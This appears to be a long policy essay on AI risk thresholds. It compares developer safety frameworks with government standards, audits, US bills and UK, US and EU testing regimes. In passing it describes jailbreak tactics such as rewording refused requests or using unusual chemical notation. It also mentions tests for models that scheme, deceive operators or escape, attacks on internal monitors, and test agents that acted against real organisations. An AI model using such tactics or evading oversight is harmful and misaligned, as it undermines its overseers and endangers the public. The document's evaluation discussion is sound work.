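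The simplest measure of risk is probability multiplied by severity. A one in 100 chance each year of an attack that does $1 billion of damage is an expected loss of $10 million a year. Regulators in other industries work with much smaller probabilities. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant each year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

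Multiplying a harm's probability by its cost can hide differences that people care about. A one in 100,000 chance of losing $1 trillion has an expected cost of $10 million, but few governments would treat it like a $10 million repair bill. A regulator can account for this by setting several limits, with a lower permitted probability for worse outcomes.

Koessler and colleagues recommend using a risk threshold mainly to help set a capability threshold, then relying on the capability threshold for most decisions. Suppose, for example, that 200 criminal groups a year attempt a cyberattack that would cause $1 billion in damage, and that each has a one in 10,000 chance of success without AI. That averages 0.02 successful attacks a year, or one every 50 years. If a regulator decides that a new model may add at most 0.01 successful attacks a year, the total may rise to 0.03, and each group's chance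 of success may rise to 1.5 in 10,000. The model may therefore make attackers at most one and a half times as likely to succeed, and evaluators can look for an effect of that size in an uplift study.

The answer depends heavily on the number of groups. If only 20 are trying, the same risk limit allows a model that makes them six times as successful. Koessler and colleagues thought estimates of AI risk were still too unreliable to be the only basis for a release decision, and this dependence is one reason why. With a capability threshold, the evaluator does not have to do this calculation, but whoever set the threshold has made some guess about the attackers, perhaps without writing it down.

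Since 2024, lawmakers and companies have found it easier to put numbers on severity than on probability. California's SB 53 defines severity in deaths and dollars but requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a draft bill from Anthropic that uses nearly the same figures. METR's (2025) template, which draws mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, sorts risks into tiers, but METR added that it did not believe the template would reduce risks to acceptable levels. A developer could therefore follow official guidance closely and still have a framework that an experienced evaluator might think too weak.

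Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, suggests a way to estimate the probabilities. The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter wants it to require the same for the most severe AI risks. Insurers who price terrorism also have little history to go on, but they must still name a figure. The figure could easily be wrong, but others could at least examine the assumptions behind it.

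### Who wants governments to set the standard

In the United States, the demand became much more organized in the autumn of 2026. In mid-September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. On 16 September, ARI (2026) and 19 other organizations wrote to the Senate's leaders. The signatories included Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute, the Institute for Family Studies, and five individuals, among them the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and the New York assemblyman Alex Bores.

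They mainly asked that "the government, not AI companies" set binding safety standards. They also wanted mandatory independent audits and a federal law that leaves states free to add stricter rules. They argued that recent voluntary agreements cover only what the companies allow. The signatories were clear about who should set the criterion but wrote almost nothing about what it should be, and they did not propose a level of harm, a capability or a test.

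Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, went further on 7 October. According to the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), she wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write "clear, transparent, measurable, risk-based standards" for systems that could cause catastrophic harm. Developers could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met the standards. Systems with dangerous capabilities would face closer review, and open-source models would have separate standards.

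Government and outside experts would share the testing. An aide told Roll Call that tests of whether a model can design a biological or nuclear weapon might need national security expertise, while a third party might be able to test whether agents deceive their operators or escape (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). This division is sensible because only some threat models rely on secret information.

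Cantwell's framework was still a set of principles, with no bill text or settled penalties, and she was not part of the negotiations over the Senate leadership's bill. Her position had become stricter since earlier in the year, when she co-sponsored a bill for NIST's AI center to develop voluntary testing standards.

Some of the support comes from outside the United States and from industry. In the UK, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists gaps in regulation, the first of which is "Define the harms and acceptable risks". Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, and for governments to set safety and robustness standards. Microsoft wants governments to build on existing industry practice but keep authority over the requirements.

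### A federal hazard scale

The most concrete proposal is *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026). It names no author, so readers can't tell whose expertise or interests shaped it and have to judge it on its content.

Under the proposal, NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would jointly write a scale of hazard levels for AI, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each level would have required safeguards, which would be stronger for more dangerous models. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months, with a plan for implementing them.

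One proposal would place a team of federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to their facilities and models. The examiners would check that each model's safeguards match its level. The proposal is based on federal oversight of major financial institutions and nuclear power plants. To limit the examiners' power, it restricts them to national security and keeps them out of content moderation and business decisions. A separate part would require risk assessments and independent tests for AI used in high-risk military and intelligence work.

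The result would be a little like OpenAI's High and Critical levels, except that the government would write both the levels and the safeguards. An evaluator could place models from different companies on one scale, and each model's level would determine which safeguards it needed.

The scale is based on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear hazards and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's biosafety levels. These are good precedents for who should be in charge but less helpful on measurement. The Department of Energy can sort its nuclear facilities largely by the type and amount of radioactive material they hold, and a laboratory usually knows which pathogen it is handling. An evaluator has no comparable quantity to measure in an AI model. A model can also move up the scale a few months after release if someone gives it better tools. Checking the levels against real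 incidents would help most in cybersecurity, where attacks are common, and least for biological weapons, where the aim is to have no incidents at all.

### Do outsiders know enough?

Describing attackers and judging how much risk is acceptable draw mostly on knowledge that developers lack. Microsoft, itself a developer, cites governments' expertise and sensitive data as a reason for governments to test the most advanced models. Outsiders are more likely to go wrong when they identify the crucial capability and build the tasks, because developers know their models better. For instance, outsiders might give a model clumsy tools and conclude that it can't do something it does easily with better ones. They can reduce that risk by asking developers to comment on the tasks, without letting them set the threshold.

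The problem is more serious if nobody has the knowledge. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the main requirements of a proposed federal framework relied on methods that did not yet exist, including metrics for loss of control and self-improving AI. It also noted the lack of certified assessors. If a law requires audits before good tests exist, auditors may approve models based on scores that mean little.

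That objection is strong for loss of control, where the threat model has no human attacker and there is no obvious human expert to compare the model with. It is weaker as an argument for relying on developers, because OpenAI also needs a way to measure self-improvement before it can apply its own threshold. The lack of methods is a good reason to delay a binding threshold for these harms, whoever sets it.

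Governments can also lose the advantages of an independent definition by keeping it secret. In August, ARI (2026) wrote that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models based on unspecified criteria. Secret criteria may be independent of the companies, but developers can't prepare for them and outsiders can't argue that they are too strict or too lax. There is a better case for keeping the test questions secret, which a government can do while still publishing its definition of harm. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested keeping the questions secret to stop developers from training on them.

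### Keeping a definition up to date

Some parts of a definition of harm last longer than others, so rapid change in AI need not make the whole definition obsolete by the time an agency has spent a year writing it. An attack that kills 50 people will be just as bad in five years. The threat model will need changes as attackers and defenders learn, and the test tasks may be useless within months if every new model passes them. A legislature could therefore define the harm in law, have an agency revise the capability thresholds on a schedule, and let evaluators replace the tasks as needed. Cantwell wants NIST to update its standards regularly. The hazard-scale proposal sets a deadline for publishing the levels but none for revising them.

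Even so, an agency that has to consult the public will usually update its definition of harm more slowly than a company that can edit its own policy. If the threshold becomes too low, most new models will cross it and the test result will no longer distinguish between them. It would be worse if a new kind of danger appeared that the definition didn't mention. Unless evaluators were allowed to report it anyway, an official list could limit them as much as a company's does.

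An uplift study can understate a model's risk if people in the comparison group are allowed to use last year's model as well as an internet search, because each new model may then seem to add very little. Suppose the limit is that a model may make novices at most 1.5 times as successful, and five models in a row each make them 1.4 times as successful as the one before. No model exceeds the limit, yet novices with the fifth are more than five times as successful as novices with no model. Companies that judge acceptable risk partly by what their competitors have released face the same problem. An independent body could prevent it by always comparing with people who have no AI, though it may struggle to recruit people who still work without it.

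## The case for combining the two

People who want evaluators to use both criteria argue that comparing what a company did with what it promised shows only whether it kept its word. To find out whether the model is safe enough, evaluators also need a definition of harm that doesn't depend on those promises.

The US Department of Agriculture used both kinds of criterion for meat and poultry. If a plant followed its own safety plan and its meat still failed the department's salmonella test, the plan was probably bad. A disagreement between a developer's threshold and an independent definition of harm is similarly useful because it shows that at least one of them should be re-examined.

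The developers' industry body and a large group of researchers and evaluators have each produced a detailed design for this kind of work.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three functions

The Frontier Model Forum is a group of companies that develop frontier models. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how those companies use outside assessors, or are considering using them. Assessors can have three functions, which the Forum calls confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

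In confirmation, assessors check the developer's own work. They can rerun its tests, usually those with results that are surprising or close to a threshold. If a developer reports that a model falls just short of its threshold for autonomous AI research, a rerun may show that the result depended on a scoring error or the exact wording of the prompts. Assessors can also review the design of the tests without running them. They might ask whether a quiz about pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or only knowledge of microbiology. Or they can check the developer's argument, from the test results to the decision to release, for weak steps such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

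Each of these checks misses some problems. Rerunning a flawed test exactly as before will reproduce its misleading result. A design review can't catch mistakes staff made while running the test. Assessors who review the whole argument work mostly from documents, which describe how safeguards are meant to work rather than how they perform under attack.

To test robustness, assessors choose their own methods. The Frontier Model Forum's examples include METR's tasks for autonomous AI research and Apollo Research's techniques for detecting models that scheme against their developers. Assessors can also attack the safeguards as a criminal would, by rewording a refused request, pressing it over a long conversation or writing a chemical's name in an unusual notation. According to the Forum, such attacks show that training a model to refuse often changes it only superficially, so the harmful capability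 remains accessible.

In supplementation, outsiders help the developer's own team. A biosecurity specialist might design a test the company lacks the expertise to write, or a contractor might provide extra staff during a busy period. This can improve the company's tests, but it is not much of an outside check, and someone who helped design a test should not later confirm it.

The developer keeps nearly all the decisions. It sets the thresholds, chooses the assessors, decides when they start and how deeply they look, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Forum wants assessors to receive only the minimum information they need, and it even allows sufficiently independent company staff to do some of the open-ended testing.

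The Forum's design therefore gives assessors more freedom over methods than over criteria. An assessor testing for robustness picks the tasks but mostly tests the developer's own safety claims. Open-ended testing may turn up a danger that the framework leaves out, and the Forum welcomes that, but the design has no independent standard for deciding how serious the danger is.

It is also partly circular. The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from the thresholds, and that models close to them might also benefit from independent testing. But the developer sets the thresholds, and mostly the developer's own tests show how far the model is from them. If a threshold is too high, a dangerous model will look comfortably below it, and the developer may never order the independent test that would have exposed the mistake. The simplest fix would be to do some independent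 testing of every new frontier model, whatever the developer's own results.

### Frontier AI auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) goes further towards combining the two. It defines an audit as both verifying a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both parts require deep, secure access to information the company does not publish. The paper lists 48 authors, including staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so some of them work for organizations that might be hired to do the audits.

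An invented example shows why both parts are needed. Suppose a company claims that its filter blocks 99 per cent of requests for help with biological weapons. The auditors verify this by running the filter on a fresh set of requests and checking that it is switched on in every product, and they find that the claim is true. They then evaluate whether 99 per cent is good enough. If each attempt has a separate 1 per cent chance of getting through, someone who tries 200 times will succeed twice on average. The filter therefore won't stop a patient attacker unless the company also notices and bans people who keep trying.

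The "relevant standards" in the definition come from the company's own policies, the regulations that apply to it, and industry best practices. The company's policies let auditors check whether it kept its commitments, while regulations can provide an independent definition of harm. Best practices are only partly independent, because the companies themselves develop many of them.

Auditors would also look beyond the dangers that a framework covers. Brundage and colleagues want them to examine deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by the model, theft and tampering, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would assess the company as a whole, including models that only its own staff use. They could choose their own measures and criteria rather than having to accept the company's. The company could correct factual errors in the report but not influence its conclusions.

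Readers of an audit also need to know how much the auditors had to take on trust. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show this. The lowest, AAL-1, matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI. AAL-2 is the near-term goal it sets for the leading companies. At that level, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and consider risks across the whole company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

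This design leaves the developer responsible for its own safety work and governments responsible for regulation. That division is reasonable, but the second half of the audit then depends on someone else having written a good standard. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditors need meaningful standards and that companies need strong incentives to comply with them. Where no regulation sets a level of acceptable risk, auditors can compare a company only with its own policies and with industry practice. If every developer has set its cyber threshold too high, each will look normal.

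### Three bills in Congress

Congress could supply the missing standard, but bipartisan talks among senators did not produce one. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that by 29 September it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the election. By early December, however, other members of Congress had made three serious proposals.

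*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares three AI bills. Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. None of the bills would override stronger state laws. The bills differ on who defines the harm and who does the testing.

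| Bill | Who defines the harm | Who tests |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The government, in standards that models must meet | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| MONITOR Act | The regulator, when it decides whether to approve a release | Independent verification organizations |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Nobody at federal level in binding form | Independent verification organizations |

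The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, combines the two criteria most directly. It would require companies to write safety frameworks and their models to meet government standards. The sponsors explain their aims in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Jacobs, a Democrat, objects that "the companies write their own rules" and wants a law under which safety never depends on "a company's promise". Maloy, a Republican, puts more weight on clear rules and outside checks on the companies' work.

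Government evaluators would test models before the company used them internally as well as before it released them, which matters because some of the incidents in 2026 involved unreleased models. The main weakness is timing. Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, while the Commerce Secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would begin almost immediately. The Secretary might therefore have to decide what is too dangerous before the standards are in force.

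Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get a license before releasing an advanced model. Private organizations would test the models, and the government would decide whether to license them. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had earlier praised the idea of placing "truly independent monitors" within AI companies. Licensing would let the government enforce its view of harm, but each decision would be only a yes or no. If the regulator refuses a license without giving reasons, outsiders won't know whether the model was dangerous or the company had failed to follow its own rules.

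The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the original in July 2026, and Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte formally joining the new version. Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation who supported the original bill, explains that it would license private organizations to judge whether each very large developer's framework, if properly followed, would adequately reduce catastrophic risk. This is an appealing way to combine the two criteria, because the company writes the framework but can't be the only judge of whether it is good enough.

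The difficulty is defining "adequate." A legal definition of catastrophic risk would help. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, examines an earlier draft that led to the FRONTIER Act. That draft defined catastrophic risk more broadly than California does, because the deaths or damage did not have to come from a single incident. But defining catastrophe does not settle what probability of one is acceptable. Without binding federal standards, each verification organization would have to decide that for itself, and companies would have a reason to hire the most lenient one.

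People also disagree about whether the government should do the testing itself. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece favoring private verifiers, argues that the government can't simply pay its own agency to run the tests because the tests don't exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that there are only about five frontier labs, so the government might be able to assess them faster and more independently than a private industry built from scratch. It adds that any requirement to pass an assessment will be only as strong as the agency's staff and tools. Who should define harm is a separate question, because a private organization can test against a public standard if one exists.

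Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Anthropic could benefit from rules that it can afford to follow and smaller rivals can't. But it already writes its own thresholds, so it would have less control over the criterion if the government wrote the standard. The charge would be much more serious if Anthropic drafted the government's standard.

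### A kept promise and a dangerous model

A combined approach needs a rule for cases in which the two criteria lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards once its model can break into hardened networks without human help. The evaluators find that the model can't do this but can break into ordinary hospital networks for a few dollars each. The developer has kept its promise, even though this capability is too dangerous under a published government standard.

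The government's standard should prevail in the decision on release. The developer promised to act at a certain point, but the hospitals' patients never agreed that this was soon enough. The evaluators should still report that the company complied with its framework, because it has done nothing dishonest and should not be punished as if it had broken a promise. It needs to add safeguards and lower its threshold.

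The government must have published its standard beforehand so that the company could prepare for it. The finding also has to be reliable. Suppose that 10 in every 100 frontier models are dangerous, and that a test flags 90 per cent of the dangerous models and 10 per cent of the safe ones. It will flag nine dangerous models and nine safe ones, so a flagged model has only an even chance of being dangerous. That is a good reason to delay its release but a poor reason to ban it permanently. Suppose a second team then tests the 18 flagged models with a different, equally accurate method whose errors are unrelated to those of the first. It will flag about eight of the dangerous models and one of the safe ones, so a model that fails both tests has about a 90 per cent chance of being dangerous. The improvement would be smaller in practice because real tests share some flaws, but this is still a strong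 argument for the Forum's idea of having assessors use different methods.

The evaluators should also find out why the verdicts differ. If the developer tested the model less thoroughly, better elicitation will resolve the difference. If it left out a threat model, such as criminals who look for easy targets, it should add a threshold for it. If the developer and the government disagree only about how much risk is tolerable, the government should decide.

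Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could block the model. Under the original FRONTIER Act, a verification organization could conclude that the company's framework was inadequate even though the company had followed it.

### A broken promise and no harm

Suppose a developer promises not to release a model until an outside team finishes testing its safeguards. After a rival announces a launch, the developer releases the model two weeks before the testing ends. The team then finds that the safeguards work well and that the model is far below the government's limit.

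There is no safety reason to withdraw the model, so the independent verdict again determines what happens to it. The broken promise still matters because the company took the risk without knowing the result. A finding of no harm also covers only the dangers that someone tested for. Evaluators have to take some of what a company tells them on trust, so after a breach they should trust it less. In Brundage and colleagues' terms, they should aim for a higher assurance level and directly check some statements they had previously accepted.

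Similarly, under the draft that led to the FRONTIER Act, an event could count as a critical safety incident even if it caused no actual harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

Some broken promises deserve much more lenient treatment. A framework might require a test that has become useless because every new model passes it. If staff replace it with a harder test and forget to update the document, they have broken a promise but made the model safer. The evaluators should record the breach and explain that it did no damage, and the company should correct its framework. If evaluators treated this as severely as the rushed release, companies would make vaguer promises.

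Cases where a company has promised more than the government requires are harder to decide. Suppose a developer promises never to release a model that gives substantial help to trained biologists, while the government's limit covers only help to novices. The developer then releases a model that substantially helps biologists but not novices. If the stricter criterion always applied, the government would have to block this model while allowing identical ones from companies that had promised nothing. But if the government ignored the promise, companies could claim to be more cautious than they are.

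The government should allow the release, and the evaluators should publish the breach. Under California's SB 53, the company could also face a penalty. More generally, the safety verdict should decide whether a model can be released, and the compliance verdict should decide how far to trust the company and whether to penalize it. Evaluators need to publish the two verdicts separately because a single grade would hide the difference between an honest company with a dangerous model and a careless company with a safe one.

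### Who has time to do both?

The strongest practical objection to combining the criteria is that there are too few evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum found that few organizations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that people who understand both AI and a field such as biosecurity are rare. A small team with a few weeks of access could spend all that time tracing internal approvals and never test the model properly.

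But the same people don't have to do both jobs. An accounting firm could run the compliance review, as Homewood and colleagues suggest, while technical evaluators test for harm. The two teams would need to share what they find. If the accountants learn that a company skipped one of its own cyber tests, the evaluators should know before they decide what to test next.

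## What government institutes test against in practice

Government bodies in the UK, the United States and the European Union either test frontier models already or have the power to do so. All three use both independent criteria and developers' own, but in different ways. None has published a capability level above which a company may not release a model.

| | Who picks the risks | Who sets the threshold | What the public sees | What follows |
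|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The AI Security Institute | Nobody in law | Selected results and some testing tools | Nothing automatic |
| United States | The president, who chose cyberattacks | The director of the National Security Agency | Neither the test nor the threshold | Early government access, if the developer agrees |
| European Union | The Code of Practice names four; companies look for others | Each company, which must justify its choice | Summaries, in some cases | Orders to reduce the risk or withdraw the model, and fines |

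### The UK institute measures without a pass mark

The UK institute has chosen its own subjects from the start. In February 2024, three months after its launch, the AI Safety Institute (2024), as it was then called, published its approach to testing. It would examine whether models help people make chemical or biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, how they affect individuals and society, what they can do on their own, and how easily users can get round their safeguards. After consulting companies and academics, it picked areas where the risk was serious and plausible and where it had the expertise or could find a partner who did. It also decided which models to test, using estimates of how dangerous each might be that drew on the computing power used in training and how widely the model would be available.

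The institute described itself as a secondary check and "not a regulator". It did not aim to designate any system as "safe", and it took no responsibility for a company's decision to release one. It kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent anyone from manipulating the tests, and it planned to publish only some of its results.

Most of this still holds, though the institute is now much larger and busier. By December 2025, when it published its first Frontier AI Trends Report, the AI Security Institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems. Its interests also extend well beyond any developer's framework. The posts listed in its *Updates on AISI's work* cover how models help with fraud, how they persuade people, whether they flatter users, and whether they admit to being AI when asked. None of these is among the three categories that OpenAI tracks.

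The institute usually publishes comparisons. In 2024 it reported that models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions had risen from about 5 per cent to 60 per cent in two years. In 2026 it found that two leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. These findings help ministers estimate how long the country has to prepare before criminals can run models with these capabilities on their own machines, but they don't show whether a model is too dangerous to release.

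That approach makes sense for this institute, which has no mandate to decide how much risk the public should bear, but it leaves someone else to decide what the results mean. A company can read the same figures as reassuring or alarming, and its own framework is the only document that commits it to act on them.

The institute has helped companies with those frameworks. It announced a conference on them in September 2024, and in February 2025 it published papers on how safety cases could help developers carry out the plans in the frameworks. In 2026 it described how its staff test developers' own safeguards by attacking the monitoring systems that companies use internally. The institute has therefore never worked only from independent definitions.

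It has also become less secretive. It released Inspect, its software for running tests, in 2024, and more of its research tools in June 2026. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use Inspect. Access to the software can show a developer exactly how a test runs without revealing the questions.

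The institute's biggest weakness is its access to models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it has no legal power to make a company share a model and depends on the companies' goodwill. Other governments can also interfere. In September 2026, the White House asked companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them, a restriction that lasted 17 days. The institute therefore has a reason to choose tests that companies find useful, although nothing in its published work shows that it has dropped a subject for that reason.

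Testing can also stop because of an institute's own mistakes. In August 2026, the AI Security Institute reported a cyber test in which AI agents with internet access took action against real people and organisations. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and changed how it designs them. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its testing.

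The institute may eventually have something closer to a standard. On 22 September the prime minister committed the UK to work towards principles and standards for the secure development of the most capable systems. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, explains its part in that work. The institute wants to develop best practice with developers that could later inform formal technical standards, but it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". One reason it gives is that risks now appear earlier, while companies are still developing a model, so a test shortly before release would come too late.

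If that succeeds, the UK will have a written standard that every developer helped shape. Companies would probably accept it more readily than one written without them, and it would draw on what they know. It would count as an independent definition only if the institute could still set a limit that the companies opposed.

### The United States has a secret threshold

The US government has gone further than the British in one respect, by ordering officials to set a threshold. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave three departments 60 days to create a test and a framework for using it. The departments were the Treasury, the Department of War through the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Department of Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency.

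The test is a classified process that measures how good AI models are at cyber operations. Officials also had to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model has reached that level, after consulting other officials. Critics dislike this arrangement because the agency has its own uses for such models.

The framework is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government can choose together. The 30 days therefore count back from that release, which may come well before the public can use the model.

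The purpose is mainly defensive. Elsewhere in the order, the president told officials to set up a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws, and to help agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals and community banks, use covered models where appropriate. Defenders should have early access to a model that crosses the NSA's threshold, whereas a model that crosses OpenAI's Critical threshold needs stronger safeguards. The two thresholds might be at about the same level of capability and still lead to quite different actions, so calling a model "covered" doesn't show that anyone considers it unsafe to release.

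The order also rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory license or approval for new models. A developer can decline to take part, and the order contains no penalty for doing so. In practice, the administration may be stricter. ARI complained in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria, which would be much more power than the order gives it. If ARI is right, informal pressure from the White House matters more to companies than anything in the order.

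Officials finished the framework in August 2026 and did not publish it. People outside the government therefore know who decides whether a model is covered, but not where the threshold is or what participating companies have agreed to. Developers can learn a little more by submitting models. If the NSA says one model is not covered but a slightly better one is, the developer knows roughly where the threshold is. A company that submits many models will learn more than a rival that submits one, even though the system is meant to treat them alike.

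The threshold also covers only one kind of harm, hacking. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. The president chose hacking as the risk to test for when he signed the order, and the officials who built the test were not instructed to add others.

The order gives little role to the government's civilian testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The order's section on testing does not mention CAISI and gives only a consulting role to the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency. CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 jointly with its British counterpart in 2024. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025.

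The center has kept working, however. In July 2026 it and the UK institute published a joint assessment, which found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks. CAISI also seems to have changed its name again, since the UK institute's October statement names the "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence" as a technical partner.

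The United States therefore has two kinds of government testing. The civilian center publishes some comparisons between models, much as the UK institute does. The security agencies apply a threshold that nobody outside can examine. A company that wants to know what the government considers dangerous will learn it privately from the security agencies.

### The EU names the risks and companies set the limits

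European law gives officials much stronger powers, but it leaves the exact thresholds to the companies. The AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the figure in California's SB 53. Exceeding that number makes a developer subject to the rules, but it doesn't mean the model has been judged dangerous.

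The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how a developer can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show its compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and Meta refused.

In its chapter on safety and security, the Code names four risks that every signatory has to assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
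- loss of human control over the model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

Signatories also have to look for other systemic risks their models might create. Many critics of declared thresholds want a shared list like this. For OpenAI, the list adds loss of control and manipulation to the categories in the company's own framework.

The companies then decide how much of each risk is acceptable. For each of the four risks, a signatory must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The company explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and it must leave a safety margin for errors in its estimates. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must not go ahead with the model until it has reduced the risk.

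These conditions rule out some of the worst thresholds. A company can't define a tier so vaguely that no test could show whether a model had reached it, and once a model reaches the highest tier, the company has to write a higher one. But the Code doesn't specify how capable a model must be to reach each tier. One signatory might require new safeguards when a model can attack a small business, and another only when it can attack a power grid. Both could have measurable tiers, a safety margin and a written justification.

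Signatories must let qualified independent evaluators test their models, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is about as safe as one that has already gone through the process. The second is for a signatory that has searched early and still can't find a qualified evaluator, in which case it must allow for the extra uncertainty. Few organisations can do this work, so signatories could use the second exception quite often.

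Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office their frameworks and a detailed report on each model. They have to publish summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. Outsiders will often have to trust that the AI Office has read the justification carefully.

The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself if it can't tell from the documents it has requested whether a company is complying with the law. It can do the same to investigate systemic risk across the EU, especially after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It can demand access through the model's interface or by other technical means, including the source code, and can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

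The first kind of evaluation is close to a compliance review, since a signatory relies partly on its own commitments to show that it obeys the law. The second kind requires a definition of harm independent of the company. The AI Act defines systemic risk only broadly, in terms of large-scale effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. No test score corresponds to that definition, so the AI Office would have to choose the threat model, tasks and threshold, and defend those choices if the company went to court.

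Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's powers to enforce these rules on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. If an evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce that risk. It can also restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it. Fines go up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. The maximum penalty for a violation in California is $1 million.

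Those powers could give the AI Office considerable influence over the thresholds even if it never writes any. The Code calls for "appropriate" tiers, and officials can tell a company that its tiers are not appropriate. If they did this consistently, their objections would gradually create a common standard. Other developers and outside evaluators could learn from that standard only if the AI Office published its reasons.

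### How GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026 the UK institute published a result that shows how a government evaluator can use an independent test to check a company's threshold. Two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the institute had built.

The AI Security Institute tests models on networks it calls cyber ranges, where a model has to plan an attack, carry out many steps in order and recover when one fails. One range, The Last Ones, simulated a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. The institute reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. Mythos completed 22 of the 32 steps on average.

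The designers of The Last Ones left a route through the network for models to find. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the new range has stronger security controls and no planted route. The institute's cyber team explains in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it wanted to know whether a model could find and exploit a way in by itself. The range simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute built it over five months with SpecterOps, a security firm, and that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

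The institute tested three models with their cyber safeguards switched off. It used a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November.

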